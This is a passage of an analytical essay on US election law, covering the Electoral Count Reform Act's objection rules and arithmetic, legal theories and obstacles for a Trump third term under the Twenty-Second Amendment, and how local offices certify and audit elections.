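Neither objection would have reached a debate under the new law. The signatures somewhat understate the support in the House, because in 2021 an objection needed only one representative's signature. The 121 and 138 representatives who voted to reject the states' votes would have been more than enough. The Senate requirement is harder to meet. Only six or seven senators voted for the objections after the attack on the Capitol, and two fewer voted for the Arizona objection than had signed it.

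A party with 50 Senate seats would need two-fifths of its senators to sign an objection to reach the threshold of 20, and an incumbent with a firmer hold on his party than Trump had in January 2021 could probably get them. The threshold would have stopped the 2005 objection to Ohio's votes, in which one House Democrat and one Senate Democrat forced a debate over long lines and voting machines. The Senate rejected that objection by 74 votes to 1.

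Objectors who met the threshold could delay the count, but objections alone could not use up the two weeks between the start of the count and the end of the president's term. Muller estimates that objections would take about two and a half hours per state, or just over three days for 30 states. Objections to every state and the District of Columbia would take a little over five days of continuous work. The law also restricts overnight breaks, and from the fifth day after the session begins neither chamber may take another.

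### How rejecting votes changes the majority

To win, a candidate needs a majority of the electors "appointed", which is normally 270 votes. If Congress upholds a certification objection, the state's electors no longer count as appointed, so the number needed to win falls. If Congress upholds a vote objection, the electors still count as appointed even though Congress doesn't count their votes. The Act doesn't expressly address that second situation, but the Congressional Research Service, Protect Democracy and Muller all conclude that the number needed to win would stay at 270.

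The difference is large. Biden won 306 electoral votes to Trump's 232 in 2020, and the table applies the current rules to that result.

| States rejected | Biden's votes | Trump's votes | After certification objections | After vote objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona and Pennsylvania (31 votes) | 275 | 232 | 254 needed; Biden wins | 270 needed; Biden wins |
| Those two and Georgia (47) | 259 | 232 | 246 needed; Biden wins | 270 needed; nobody wins, and the House chooses |
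| All seven states with alternate electors (84) | 222 | 232 | 228 needed; Trump wins | 270 needed; nobody wins, and the House chooses |

The two objections that Congress debated in 2021 could therefore not have changed the outcome. Congress would have had to reject at least 37 of Biden's electoral votes through vote objections to deny him a majority, or at least 75 through certification objections for Trump to win outright. Protect Democracy points out that the recalculation makes it harder to force an election into the House by disputing a state's certificate. It doesn't protect against vote objections.

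### The count in January 2025

This arithmetic came up in December 2024, before the ECRA's first use, when two lawyers, Evan Davis and David Schulte, argued in The Hill that Congress could block Trump from taking office by refusing to count his votes. Tillman (2025), in *Misconstruing the Electoral Count Act*, replied that the two kinds of objection have different effects on the number of votes needed for a majority. Tillman wrote that following the lawyers' advice would not have made Kamala Harris president and would at most have delayed a Republican presidency. Harris had 226 electoral votes, and after a vote objection she would still have needed 270.

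Congress never had to decide, because nobody objected when Harris, the losing candidate, presided over the count on 6 January 2025. In Muller's view, there was no real chance of a viable objection, since Trump had won 312 electoral votes and Republicans controlled both chambers. Harris had also conceded, so this was an easy first test. The more dangerous case is an incumbent who has lost, refuses to admit it and has allies in charge of Congress.

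### What "regularly given" means

Congress did not define the phrase "regularly given" in the 2022 Act, just as it had not in 1887. Muller reads it as "cast pursuant to law" and thinks it concerns only what electors do after their state has appointed them. On that reading, a vote might not be regularly given if the elector took a bribe, voted on the wrong day or voted for someone who cannot legally be president. In 1873 Congress refused to count three votes from Georgia for Horace Greeley, who had died before the electors met.

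On that reading, the Arizona, Pennsylvania and Ohio objections were all improper, since they concerned how the states had run their elections. The 1969 objection came closer to the phrase's meaning because it concerned a North Carolina elector who had been expected to vote for Nixon but voted for George Wallace. Both chambers let his vote stand.

Two earlier drafts of the reform, one of which the House passed, listed the permitted objections. Muller defends keeping the general phrase because a list could become out of date if the Constitution changed. There is a good case for that, and the phrase is broad enough to cover a candidate whom the Constitution bars from office. But the same members who voted for the objections in 2021 would interpret it. The Act also requires them to state their ground "without argument", so an objection can use the right words and give no reasons. The strongest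 protection against abuse is the provision that makes the governor's certificate conclusive, because a member would have to ignore it to object over drop boxes or late ballots.

### A governor or county that refuses

A governor might refuse to certify an opponent's victory. The Act makes certification a duty with a deadline, and state courts can order officials to perform clear legal duties. The opponent can also use the fast track in federal court. Election Law Blog argues that the Fourteenth Amendment would let federal courts stop any part of a state government from manipulating the count for partisan ends.

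A governor who then defied the court would be a harder problem. A court-ordered certificate replaces any other, but the Act doesn't name anyone to sign it if the governor still refuses. A judge could hold the governor in contempt and might be able to direct another official to sign, but time would be short. If the state ended up with no lawful certificate, its electors would drop out of the total, as they would after a certification objection. An incumbent in Trump's position in 2020 would have needed governors to defy courts in states worth at least 75 electoral votes. Even Republican governors whom Trump publicly attacked certified the results that year.

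Counties have less power, and the Act does not mention them. A county board that refused to certify would hold up the state's total, and a candidate would normally have to ask a state court to intervene. Muller doubts that federal courts could simply order state officials to obey state law. The six-day deadline helps by giving the governor and the state's judges a fixed date by which they must have the county's figures.

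### A majority in both chambers

The Act could not stop majorities in both chambers from rejecting valid votes, and the courts probably couldn't either. Muller argues that judges could not review the count because the Constitution commits it to Congress, and compares this to an appeals court's refusal in 1986 to review how the House had settled a contested seat.

He thinks such majorities are unlikely, because a party that has just lost the presidency would have to win both chambers in the same election, with enough seats to succeed without its reluctant members. That probably understates the risk. Only a third of senators are up for election each time, and the other party kept both chambers when Nixon won in 1968 and 1972 and when George H. W. Bush won in 1988. Split results have become rarer, but an incumbent's party could still narrowly lose the White House and hold Congress.

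The better protection is that members of Congress would have to reject electoral votes openly, state by state, with every vote on record. In 2021 most Republican senators voted against both objections. That result depended on who the senators were, and voters can replace them.

### Whether one Congress can bind the next

Some scholars think Congress had no power to regulate the count by statute. *Is the Electoral Count Act Unconstitutional?* (Kesavan, 2002) argued that the core of the 1887 law was invalid, and *On the Unenforceability of the Electoral Count Act* (2017) made a related case. Rob Natelson, a constitutional scholar, objects that one session of Congress cannot bind a later one and that the Constitution requires the two chambers to act together during the count, not separately. Eastman has applied his own version of the argument to the ECRA.

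Schwartztol, who worked at Protect Democracy and in the Biden White House, replies that Congress may pass laws that help it carry out its constitutional duties, and that it has regulated the handling of electoral votes since 1792. He also argues that if each new Congress wrote its own rules, states would learn them too late to comply. Under the Twentieth Amendment, a new Congress takes office only after the states have certified their electors and the electors have voted.

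Muller takes a middle view. He thinks the Act binds Congress only as far as Congress chooses, but remains the default unless both chambers agree on something else. The chambers normally pass a resolution adopting the Act's rules before each count. In practice, then, throwing out the rules would take a majority in each chamber, just as upholding a bad objection would.

A vice president could also treat the Act as void and start rejecting votes alone, as Eastman wanted Pence to do. Members could appeal, but under the Act an appeal would seem to need signatures from one-fifth of each chamber and then majorities in both, so one friendly chamber might be enough to protect the vice president. The Act guards against this by having four tellers, two from each chamber, list the votes instead of the vice president. They may include only votes backed by a valid certificate, and must leave out any vote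 to which both chambers have upheld an objection.

### An election in the House

When a presidential election goes to the House, the state delegations choose among the three candidates with the most electoral votes. A tied delegation casts no vote, and a candidate needs 26 delegations to win. A party can control 26 delegations without a majority of representatives. In the Congress elected in 2022, Republicans controlled exactly 26, and two were evenly split.

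The ECRA closes one route to the House, since missing or rejected electors now reduce the total used to calculate a majority. It cannot change the constitutional rule that sends ties and three-way splits to the House, and objections to votes still work, as the table above shows. About 37 rejected votes and 26 loyal state delegations might be enough for an incumbent who had lost narrowly, but majorities in both chambers would first have to reject the votes.

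If Congress rejected all of a winner's votes, the loser could be the only candidate left for the House to choose from. Muller describes how the winner's party could guard against that by having one elector vote for its vice-presidential nominee for president, where state law allowed it.

### Whether AI changes any of these steps

The ECRA does not mention AI, and no presidential election has yet tested the Act against a large volume of AI-written claims. An incumbent's allies would most obviously use AI to repeat Chesebro's plan on a larger scale. AI tools can now search voter records for apparent anomalies and quickly draft affidavits and complaints, so a future campaign might file thousands of lawsuits instead of 62, more than judges could hear before the electors met.

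The Act makes filing large numbers of lawsuits much less useful than it would have been in 2020. A pending lawsuit doesn't extend the governor's deadline or make a certificate less conclusive, and fraud claims don't allow a state to prolong voting or replace its electors. After the electors meet, a state court's order no longer automatically changes which certificate counts. Judges can also combine duplicate cases, dismiss those without evidence and penalise lawyers who file false ones. Most of the 2020 cases failed because of weaknesses that filing more lawsuits would not fix.

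The risk is greatest before the deadline, between 7 November and 13 December 2028. A flood of filings could take up the time of state judges and county lawyers, and a board that wanted to delay could cite the claims as a reason. Genuine complaints might get lost among the others. The short timetable could also favour an incumbent with a friendly governor. If the governor signed a false certificate on 13 December, the real winner would have five days to prove it false. AI might then help the challenger more, by checking county returns against the certificate overnight.

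Forged certificates would be less of a problem, because governors send the real ones directly to the Archivist. In 2021 the alternate electors' papers never reached the joint session because they came without a governor's certificate.

AI could do more to help an objection in Congress, which requires no proof. An objection needs signatures from 87 representatives and 20 senators, and members are more likely to sign if many of their voters believe the election was stolen. In 2020 Trump persuaded a large share of Republicans of that without AI.

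## The Twenty-Second Amendment and the arguments for a third term

The Twenty-Second Amendment bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Trump won in 2016 and 2024, so he cannot be elected again in 2028, even if most voters want him to stay. He has talked on and off about a third term since March 2025, and a few lawyers argue that a president could serve one without winning another presidential election.

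### Why "elected" matters

The amendment's main rule is that "no person shall be elected to the office of the President more than twice." Anyone who takes over the presidency and serves more than two years of someone else's term can be elected only once, so ten years is normally the longest a president can serve.

The Constitution of 1787 put no limit on re-election. Delegates at the Constitutional Convention took at least 60 votes on how long a president should serve, who should choose him and whether he could run again. In July they approved a single seven-year term, and in September they settled on four-year terms with no limit, according to *The Twice and Future President* (Peabody and Gant, 1999), the first detailed study of the amendment's gaps. George Washington stepped down after two terms, and his successors kept to that limit until 1940. The custom did not constrain most of them,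 since only 7 of the 31 presidents between 1789 and 1933 served two consecutive terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Terms and Tenure* (2009).

Franklin D. Roosevelt broke the two-term custom by winning a third term in 1940 and a fourth in 1944. He died less than three months into the fourth. Republicans won control of Congress in 1946. Congress approved the amendment on 21 March 1947, after a House debate limited to two hours, and the states completed ratification on 27 February 1951, according to TV Azteca's *¿Puede Donald Trump reelegirse en 2028?* (2026).

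The case for a third term rests on the word "elected". The amendment limits how many times a person can be elected president, but does not address how long they may serve or whether they may return to office some other way. An early Senate draft was broader, providing that someone who had served at least 365 days in each of two terms "shall not be eligible to hold the office of President", but the final text leaves that out.

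Peabody and Gant also found evidence that weakens the point. Members of Congress used "service", "terms" and "tenure" interchangeably, and nobody in the debates seems to have imagined a two-term president coming back without an election. Congress probably created the gap by oversight. Judges who put the text first might still recognise it. When Peabody and Gant wrote, they could find no reported case that had depended on the amendment's meaning.

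### Election as vice president

In the best-known plan, Trump would run for vice president in 2028 with an ally running for president. If they won, the ally would resign soon after the inauguration and Trump would succeed him. Trump has discussed a version in which Vice President JD Vance wins and then resigns, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Third Term Ambitions Tested by Legal Experts*. The law professor Michael Dorf had already argued in 2000, in FindLaw's *The Case for a Gore-Clinton Ticket*, that Bill Clinton could lawfully become vice president and then succeed Al Gore.

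The main obstacle to a two-term president returning as vice president is the last sentence of the Twelfth Amendment, ratified in 1804. It bars anyone "constitutionally ineligible to the office of President" from the vice presidency. If the Twenty-Second Amendment makes him ineligible for the presidency, he cannot be vice president either. But if it only stops him from being elected president again, he may still be eligible.

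Peabody and Gant defend the narrower reading. They argue that in 1804 the sentence could refer only to the qualifications in Article II, under which a president must be a natural-born citizen, at least 35 years old and a US resident for 14 years. When Congress wrote the term limit more than a century later, it dropped the word "eligible" and used "elected". Coenen (2015), in *Two-Time Presidents and the Vice-Presidency*, reached the same conclusion and added that a former president who returned this way could serve the rest of the term.

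Akhil Amar, a constitutional scholar, objects that this makes the Twelfth Amendment's command irrelevant. He argues that "eligible" can mean "electable", since the words share a Latin root and standard dictionaries have long given that definition. Eugene Volokh, a legal scholar, argues that people in 1804 understood the words that way. On this reading, someone who cannot be elected president cannot be elected vice president either. Quiroga's *Unelectable Is Ineligible* (2025) takes its title from this reading. Peabody (2016), in *The Twice and Future President Revisited*, replies that Article II also uses "eligible" for its age and citizenship rules. If the word meant only "electable", those rules would not bind a person who became president without being elected, which would be an odd result.

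The plan probably still fails. "Constitutionally ineligible" most naturally covers every bar in the Constitution as it now stands, including those added after 1804. The defence is also partly circular. Its supporters must show that a former president could still lawfully become president in order to show that he can become vice president, and they cannot use succession from the vice presidency as their proof. Peabody and Gant acknowledge this and rely instead on two other routes, succession as Speaker and a choice by the House, so the vice-presidential plan works only if at least one of those routes is lawful.

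Government lawyers have considered the question at least once. In January 1960 Dwight Eisenhower, near the end of his second term, suggested at a press conference that he might run for vice president. He was probably joking. Two weeks later he said that, according to a Justice Department note, "it was absolutely legal for me to do so". William Rogers, his attorney general, wrote in 1997 that he remembered no such report and found the idea outrageous, though a newspaper had reported in 1960 that Rogers had studied it. Eisenhower's advisers seem to have assumed that he could be vice president but could not succeed to the presidency, which would pass instead to the Speaker, who might be a Democrat.

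The plan would also require a newly elected president to resign. No court would enforce a promise to do so, and the new president would have strong reasons to stay in office.

### Appointment as vice president

Alan Dershowitz, a retired Harvard law professor who once represented Trump, published *Could President Trump Constitutionally Serve a Third Term?* in 2026. In one of its scenarios, Trump would not be on the ballot. Vance or Secretary of State Marco Rubio would run for president with Donald Trump Jr. as the vice-presidential candidate. After they won, Trump Jr. would resign and the new president would nominate Trump to replace him, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's Third Term?*. The Twenty-Fifth Amendment lets a president fill a vice-presidential vacancy if a majority of each chamber of Congress confirms the nominee. The new president would then have to resign for Trump to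 become president.

This version avoids part of Amar's and Volokh's objection. Peabody points out that even if the Twelfth Amendment bars anyone who can't legally be elected president from being *elected* vice president, a president could still nominate such a person to that office and Congress could confirm them. Coenen also thinks appointment is lawful.

Garrett Epps, who reviewed the book for the Washington Monthly (2026), thinks the manoeuvre fails because a confirmation vote in Congress is an election. He also argues that Congress could not confirm a 24-year-old or a foreign-born prince, and that a two-term president is no different. This comparison assumes the point in dispute, because the age and citizenship rules restrict who may hold the office, while the term limit restricts who may be elected to it. His broader argument is stronger because the Twelfth Amendment's last sentence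 covers who may be vice president and makes no exception for appointees. If a two-term president is "ineligible", both vice-presidential plans fail.

### The Speaker, the cabinet and the House

The House can elect a Speaker who is not a member. If the presidency and vice presidency were both vacant, the Speaker would be next in line under the Presidential Succession Act of 1947, according to the National Constitution Center's *The 22nd Amendment and Presidential Service Beyond Two Terms*. A friendly House could therefore elect Trump as Speaker, and an allied president and vice president could then resign together.

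Epps objects that the Act skips a Speaker who "fails to qualify", although he admits he has never been able to work out exactly what the phrase means. Subsection (e) of the same law (3 U.S.C. § 19) is a clearer obstacle because it restricts succession to officers "eligible to the office of President under the Constitution". The Speaker's route therefore depends on the disputed meaning of "eligible", as the vice president's does.

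The same restriction applies to cabinet members. Dershowitz imagines a two-term president serving as secretary of state when the president and vice president both die, and says it is "just not clear" whether courts would intervene. He calls such events extremely unlikely, according to the Washington Examiner's *Alan Dershowitz says Constitution unclear about possibility for Trump third term*.

The remaining scenario is an election in which nobody wins a majority of electoral votes and the House chooses the president. Peabody and Gant argue that the House "chooses" a president and does not "elect" one, though they expected people to find this the most legally suspect of their six scenarios. Epps replies that the limit applies to the person, whoever does the voting. Peabody and Gant's own footnotes contain evidence for his view. The Convention's August 1787 draft, which had Congress pick the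 president, provided that he "shall not be elected a second time", so the framers were evidently willing to call a choice by Congress an election.

All these routes need the cooperation of people who could refuse.

| Route | Disputed word | Who would have to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Election as vice president | "Ineligible" (Twelfth Amendment) | The party, a majority of electors, Congress at the count, and a new president willing to resign |
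| Appointment as vice president | "Ineligible" (Twelfth Amendment) | A new president and vice president, both willing to resign, and a majority of each chamber |
| Succession as Speaker | "Eligible" (Succession Act) | A majority of the House, and a president and vice president willing to leave together |
| Succession from the cabinet | "Eligible" (Succession Act) | The Senate, which confirms cabinet members; everyone earlier in line would have to be dead, gone or disqualified |
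| Choice by the House | "Elected" (Twenty-Second Amendment) | Enough electors to leave nobody with 270 votes, then 26 state delegations |

### The claim that 2020 entitles him to another term

At a rally in Sioux City, Iowa, on 22 October 2026, Trump argued for running again without relying on a loophole in the Twenty-Second Amendment. He said he had won three times and that his opponents had cheated him out of the second win, "so I think I have the right to run again", as quoted in OK!'s *Donald Trump Says He Has 'the Right to Run Again'* (2026).

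Trump lost the 2020 election, and his lawsuits failed to show otherwise. If he had won it, 2016 and 2020 would have been his two permitted victories, and the amendment would have barred him from being elected in 2024. The only coherent version of the argument is that he deserves compensation for four years he should have served, but the amendment limits elections rather than years in office, and it has no exception for a candidate who feels cheated.

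Some people have made a narrower argument, that the limit applies only to consecutive terms. The amendment does not contain the word "consecutive", and Vyas (2026), in *No Third Term*, finds that the amendment's history also rules out this reading, so Trump's four years out of office do not reset the count.

Trump may be right in one narrow sense that he can run. Peabody and Gant note that nothing in the Constitution seems to stop a twice-elected president from campaigning, since the limit applies to being elected.

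### Changing the Constitution

The lawful way to a third term is another amendment. Two-thirds of each chamber of Congress must propose it, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, and then three-quarters of the states, which is 38, must ratify it. Thirteen states can therefore block it by doing nothing. Two-thirds of the state legislatures could also ask for a convention to propose amendments, but Congress proposed all 27 existing amendments.

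Members of both parties have tried to repeal the limit many times. Peabody and Gant list resolutions in Congress in the early 1960s and in every Congress from 1991 to the time they were writing. In 1973 a group called Citizens for Nixon '76 hired an advertising agency to campaign for repeal, but the effort collapsed as the Watergate scandal grew. A 1986 resolution attracted 65 co-sponsors while Ronald Reagan was popular, then lost support after the Iran-Contra affair. Gallup found in August 1986 that 60 per cent of Americans opposed repeal and 37 per cent favoured it. Reagan said that no president should push for repeal "with himself in mind".

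In January 2025, days after the inauguration, Representative Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, introduced a constitutional amendment that would allow Trump a third term, although IBTimes UK's report on legal experts claims that congressional Republicans have not done so. His House Joint Resolution 29 would let a president win three elections unless the first two victories were consecutive, which would exclude Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama. The House sent it to the Judiciary Committee and has not passed it, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Republicans were far short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to propose an amendment even before they lost control of both in the 2026 midterms.

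### Who would enforce the limit

The Twenty-Second Amendment does not name anyone to enforce it. If Trump ignored the loopholes and ran for president, enforcement would depend on who was willing to act at each stage.

Trump's party would have the first chance to stop a third term, by refusing to nominate him. Voices of the Atoll and Mehlhorn (2026), in *Trump's Third Term*, an opinion post by critics of Trump, argue that Republican loyalists would only need to say that nominating a candidate is different from electing one. They cite *Cousins v. Wigoda*, a 1975 Supreme Court decision that protects parties' internal choices from state interference. The decision makes it unlikely that a court would stop a convention from nominating Trump, but the case was about which delegates a convention could seat, so it doesn't settle whether a state must print an ineligible nominee's name on the ballot.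 Trump's hold on the party matters more. Hobbs, in *Trump says 2028 nominee will be 'whoever he chooses'*, reports that when a news anchor asked Trump in November 2026 about the next nominee, he mentioned an article that had answered "whoever Trump chooses" and said he felt that was true.

State officials could keep a president seeking a third term off the ballot, but *Trump v. Anderson* (2024) gives them a reason to hesitate. Colorado had tried to exclude Trump under section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars from office people who swore to support the Constitution and then engaged in insurrection. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that individual states cannot enforce that section against a presidential candidate. Voices of the Atoll and Mehlhorn conclude that states could not enforce the term limit either, which would leave enforcement to partisan politicians.

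They probably read too much into the decision. The Court relied heavily on the Fourteenth Amendment, which was designed to restrict the states and gives Congress express power to enforce it. The Twenty-Second Amendment has no such clause. Officials can also apply it by counting a candidate's past election wins, without making findings about anyone's conduct. States have excluded candidates on similarly simple grounds. In *Hassan v. Colorado* (2012), a federal appeals court let Colorado keep a naturalised citizen off its presidential ballot. Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote the opinion.

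The Court's worry that states would give different answers would still apply. If only Democratic-run states removed Trump from the ballot, he would lose few electoral votes he might have won, and Republican voters there could complain that officials had denied them a choice. Removal would matter in closely divided states, and each removal there would end up in court. Voices of the Atoll and Mehlhorn say that no Republican with authority over ballots has promised to exclude him.

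Electors are an even weaker safeguard. Parties choose them for their loyalty, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that states may enforce electors' pledges to vote for their party's candidate.

Congress would then have to decide whether to count votes for an ineligible winner. On Muller's reading, this is one of the few cases in which members could properly object that the votes were not "regularly given". But both chambers would have to uphold the objection, so if Trump's party held either one and stayed loyal, the votes would count.

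The Twentieth Amendment is another barrier. If the president-elect has "failed to qualify" by the start of the term, the vice president-elect acts as president until a president qualifies, so Trump's running mate could take office in his place. The amendment does not specify who decides whether a president-elect has qualified, and Voices of the Atoll and Mehlhorn fear that judges would use this provision as an excuse to stay out of the dispute and leave it to Congress.

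A court case before the nomination or early in the campaign would be much safer than one in January. The Supreme Court could rule while the party still had time to choose someone else, and state officials would have an order to follow. A rival candidate would be the most obvious plaintiff. The essay *A Third Term Is a Legal Problem With a Political Solution* warns that judges might struggle to settle a live case without serious unrest, and urges leaders of the president's party to reject the loopholes firmly as soon as he mentions them. That advice is sensible, but it depends on the people who have the most to lose by contradicting him.

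### What Trump has said

Trump has gone back and forth in public about a third term, sometimes within a few days. On 30 March 2025 he told NBC News that he was "not joking" about it and that there were ways to do it (MundoNow, *Trump Says He Would Love to Run Again in 2028*, 2026). In August 2025 he said he would probably not run again, though he would like to (Souza, *Trump voltou a falar em disputar eleição de 2028*, 2026). At a cabinet meeting that year he said someone else would be the Republican nominee.

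In December 2025 Dershowitz gave Trump a draft of the book in the Oval Office and told him the Constitution was unclear on a third term. Dershowitz said Trump found it "interesting as an intellectual issue" and that he did not expect Trump to run (Political Wire, *Dershowitz Says Constitutionality of Third Term Is Unclear*, 2025). The White House responded that the country would be "lucky" if Trump stayed longer (Axios, *U.S. would be "lucky" if Trump serves "even longer," White House says*, 2025).

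Talk of a third term picked up again in the summer of 2026. In June Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon said that allies were working on "a couple of alternatives" and that "we'll see what the definition of 'term limit' is". On 22 July Trump opened a speech in Georgia by saying he was there to announce his candidacy, then added, "I'm only kidding." Two days later, at the White House Correspondents' Association dinner, he put on a red "Trump 2028" hat and announced his "intention to run for a fourth term", counting 2020 as a win. He did not tell the audience he was joking, although some aides later said he had been.

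On 11 August a reporter asked Trump whether he was serious. "I'd love to run, but the law is very strong," he replied, and he did not answer when asked if that meant no. That weekend his Truth Social account posted a picture of him in the hat with the words "We are going to win". The following Monday he told reporters he would have only a few months to use the ballroom he is building at the White House before his term ended. Roll Call's *Trump keeps 2028 door cracked* (2026) reports these events, and IBTimes UK's *'The Law Is Very Strong' Trump Says Regarding Third Term* places the 11 August remark at Joint Base Andrews. By the end of August he was talking more openly about life after the presidency, according to PBS News' *Trump still suggests he may seek a 3rd term* (2026).

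In Sioux City in October, Trump said he thought the law did not allow him to run and that the wording left "not a lot of wiggle room". Moments later he claimed the right to run anyway, laughing and smiling as the crowd applauded, according to Antena 3's *Donald Trump spune că are dreptul să mai candideze*. In a podcast released on 2 November, the day before the midterms, the host asked whether he would go quietly. "Well, I'll go," Trump said, adding that he would love another campaign but that "the language is very exacting". Chowdhury reports the exchange in *Donald Trump says he'd 'love to run' for president again*.

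Most observers think Trump is teasing his opponents or protecting his influence. Michael Gerhardt, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, told Roll Call that Trump is "just messing with people" and likes to keep them off balance. David Schultz, a political scientist, told IBTimes UK that the remarks keep Trump at the centre of politics when he would otherwise look like a president on his way out. A president who cannot run again has less to offer or threaten, so Trump has a good reason to leave the question open whether or not he intends to run. Roosevelt's hedging before the 1940 election had a similar effect, keeping other Democrats "frozen", as a professor told Roll Call.

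Others take him more seriously. His niece Mary Trump, a clinical psychologist, predicted in late 2026 that he would run. In the same conversation, Joyce Vance, a former federal prosecutor, suggested that losing the legal protection of office might influence his decisions. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Will Try Running Again in 2028* (2026) reported that neither produced evidence of a plan. Voices of the Atoll and Mehlhorn reported in August that betting markets put his chance of being the 2028 nominee at barely 2 per cent, down from more than 6 per cent a year earlier.

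Trump's own words support those who doubt the legal case for a third term. He has repeatedly acknowledged that the amendment stops him, and he has never explained how he would get round it. But he kept contesting the 2020 election after his own advisers told him he had lost, so his acknowledgement is only weak evidence that he would obey the amendment.

### What AI could add

Trump has shared several AI-generated images promoting another run, though he may not actually be campaigning for one. The images cost almost nothing to make and help to keep the idea familiar, but red hats promoting a third term do much the same.

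AI could also write legal memos and court papers for any of these theories, tailored to each state. This would add little, because law reviews have published the arguments since 1999 and the 2020 attempt shows that a few lawyers can supply an ambitious president with all the theories he needs. A polished memo might give a hesitant party official or secretary of state an excuse to put Trump on the ballot, but it would not change the text that a judge has to apply.

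Most of the routes depend on the cooperation of particular people. A new president has to resign, a House majority has to elect a Speaker, or both chambers have to confirm a vice president. The law requires those people to act themselves, so AI cannot vote in Congress or sign a resignation for them. An incumbent could use AI to pressure them or to campaign among their voters, but their own ambitions would still be an obstacle.

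AI persuasion would matter more in a campaign for an amendment, because public opinion would affect the outcome. Supporters would have to win over legislators in 38 states, while opponents, using the same tools, would need to hold only 13. Congress and the states took almost four years to adopt the Twenty-Second Amendment, and Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029.

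## Locally run elections and federal pressure on them

Thousands of local offices will run the 2028 election. No federal agency prints the ballots, counts them or declares a winner, so an incumbent who wanted to change the result would have to influence many people who do not work for him. Since 2025 the Trump administration has pressured these offices in several ways, describing its actions as protecting elections from fraud.

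### Who does what

The Election Assistance Commission (EAC), an independent bipartisan agency, sets voluntary standards for voting systems and surveys election offices after each federal election. Its *2024 EAVS Data Brief* (2026) counts 6,461 election jurisdictions, with 95,815 voting locations and 772,433 poll workers. An older figure of about 10,000 jurisdictions comes from counts like the one in the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Most Election Jurisdictions Have Small Populations* (2013), which includes every township in Michigan and Minnesota, where the EAC counts only counties. Two-thirds of the jurisdictions in Pew's count had fewer than 5,000 registered voters, and only 340 had more than 100,000.

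Counties are mainly responsible for elections in 36 states, according to the National Association of Counties' *2026 Intergovernmental Roundtable* (2026). States write the rules, while local offices usually prepare the ballots, hire the poll workers and count the votes. The number of election jurisdictions varies widely by state, with 1,851 in Wisconsin, 159 in Georgia, 15 in Arizona and one in Alaska, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Election Administration and Voting Survey 2024 Comprehensive Report* (2025).

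After the polls close, local officials add up the precinct totals. Over the next few days they carry out the canvass, which *Certifying Election Results* (Muller, 2026) describes as largely an accounting exercise. They compare the number of ballots with the number of voters who checked in and investigate any difference. They also count valid provisional ballots, which people cast when their eligibility is in doubt, and any overseas ballots that the state accepts after election day. The results are then certified, first locally and then statewide.

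### Paper records and audits

A hacked or faulty machine can produce a wrong total, but paper ballots would still show how people voted. Over 98 per cent of jurisdictions use equipment that has voters mark a paper ballot or that produces a paper record, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (2025). Only 80 jurisdictions, in three states, reported using any paperless machines in 2024, and just one of them relied on those alone.

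Paper voting records help only if someone checks them. The Election Assistance Commission's 2026 brief shows how many of the 50 states, five territories and the District of Columbia reported each kind of check.

| Check | What officials do | Number reporting it, out of 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and accuracy test | Run test ballots through the machines | 52 |
| Tabulation audit | Compare a sample of paper ballots with the machine count | 40 |
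| Ballot reconciliation audit | Compare the number of ballots with the number of voters | 32 |
| Risk-limiting audit | Check randomly chosen ballots until there is strong statistical evidence that the declared winner won | 17 |
| Compliance audit | Review whether staff followed the procedures | 16 |
| Eligibility audit | Review whether the people who voted were entitled to | 10 |

In a Colorado risk-limiting audit, bipartisan teams enter the votes from randomly selected paper ballots into a state tool, which compares them with the machine's record. The closer the race, the more ballots they check. If too many don't match, they check more, up to a full hand count. Wisconsin uses a large fixed sample. According to the Wisconsin Elections Commission's *2024 Post-Election Voting Equipment Audit Report*, officials audited more than 327,000 ballots by hand after the 2024 election, nearly a tenth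 of the votes cast.

These state-reported figures are approximate, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Election Administration and Voting Survey (EAVS)* (2025) warns that some answers may be inaccurate or incomplete. Even so, 16 states and territories did not report a tabulation audit, and in some of them a counting error might go unnoticed unless a candidate asked for a recount.

### One state or the whole country

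To win in 2020, Trump needed to reverse the result in at least three states. Reversing Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin, which had a combined 37 electoral votes, would have produced a tie and sent the choice to the House. Those three states have 2,025 election jurisdictions. Changing the outcome would not require corrupting all of them, but each false total would have to survive a separate canvass, and in many places an audit, with both parties observing.

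Changing the result in Georgia alone would have been difficult. The 11,780 votes that Trump wanted Raffensperger to find come to about 74 in each of the state's 159 counties. Adding 74 votes in every county would take accomplices all over the state. Adding them all in one large county would take far fewer people but leave a big discrepancy in a place that lawyers and journalists watch closely. A hand count of the paper ballots would probably expose either scheme.

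Smaller races have much less protection. The Statehouse News Bureau's *Election results headed for certification, with winners in three Ohio House races* (2026) describes how a law firm representing Republican candidates challenged provisional ballots in six Ohio counties after the 2026 midterms. The voters had moved between counties without updating their registration and had voted at the correct new precinct. All six boards counted the ballots. One Republican state representative had led by 19 votes before losing, and in another race the Republican led by 56 votes before a recount. With margins this small, one board's decision on a few dozen ballots could determine the winner.

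A Senate race falls in between, because an incumbent trying to keep control of the chamber might need to change only one state's result.

### Boards that refuse to certify

In June 2022 the commissioners of Otero County, New Mexico, refused to certify a primary election because of general suspicions, without evidence, but certified it days later. Muller compares certifying officials to a worker who fits windscreen wipers on a car assembly line. The worker can stop the line if a car arrives with three tyres, but not to check whether the engine was built properly. Officials can pause if a county's results are missing or show zero votes, but they have no authority to reinvestigate the election.

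Courts have mostly held that local officials must certify election results. In November 2022 two Republican supervisors in Cochise County, Arizona, Tom Crosby and Peggy Judd, delayed certification, citing concerns about equipment that the state had tested and certified. A judge ruled that the board was "duty bound" to certify on time (Michigan Public, 2022). Judd later pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received 90 days of unsupervised probation and a fine of up to $500 (Axios, *Cochise Supervisor Judd takes plea deal in case over delayed 2022 election*, 2024). Crosby continued to fight a felony case, and in January 2026 the Arizona Supreme Court declined to hear his claim of legislative immunity (MacDonald-Evoy, *Supreme Court rejects Crosby's appeal over legislative immunity in election certification case*, 2026).

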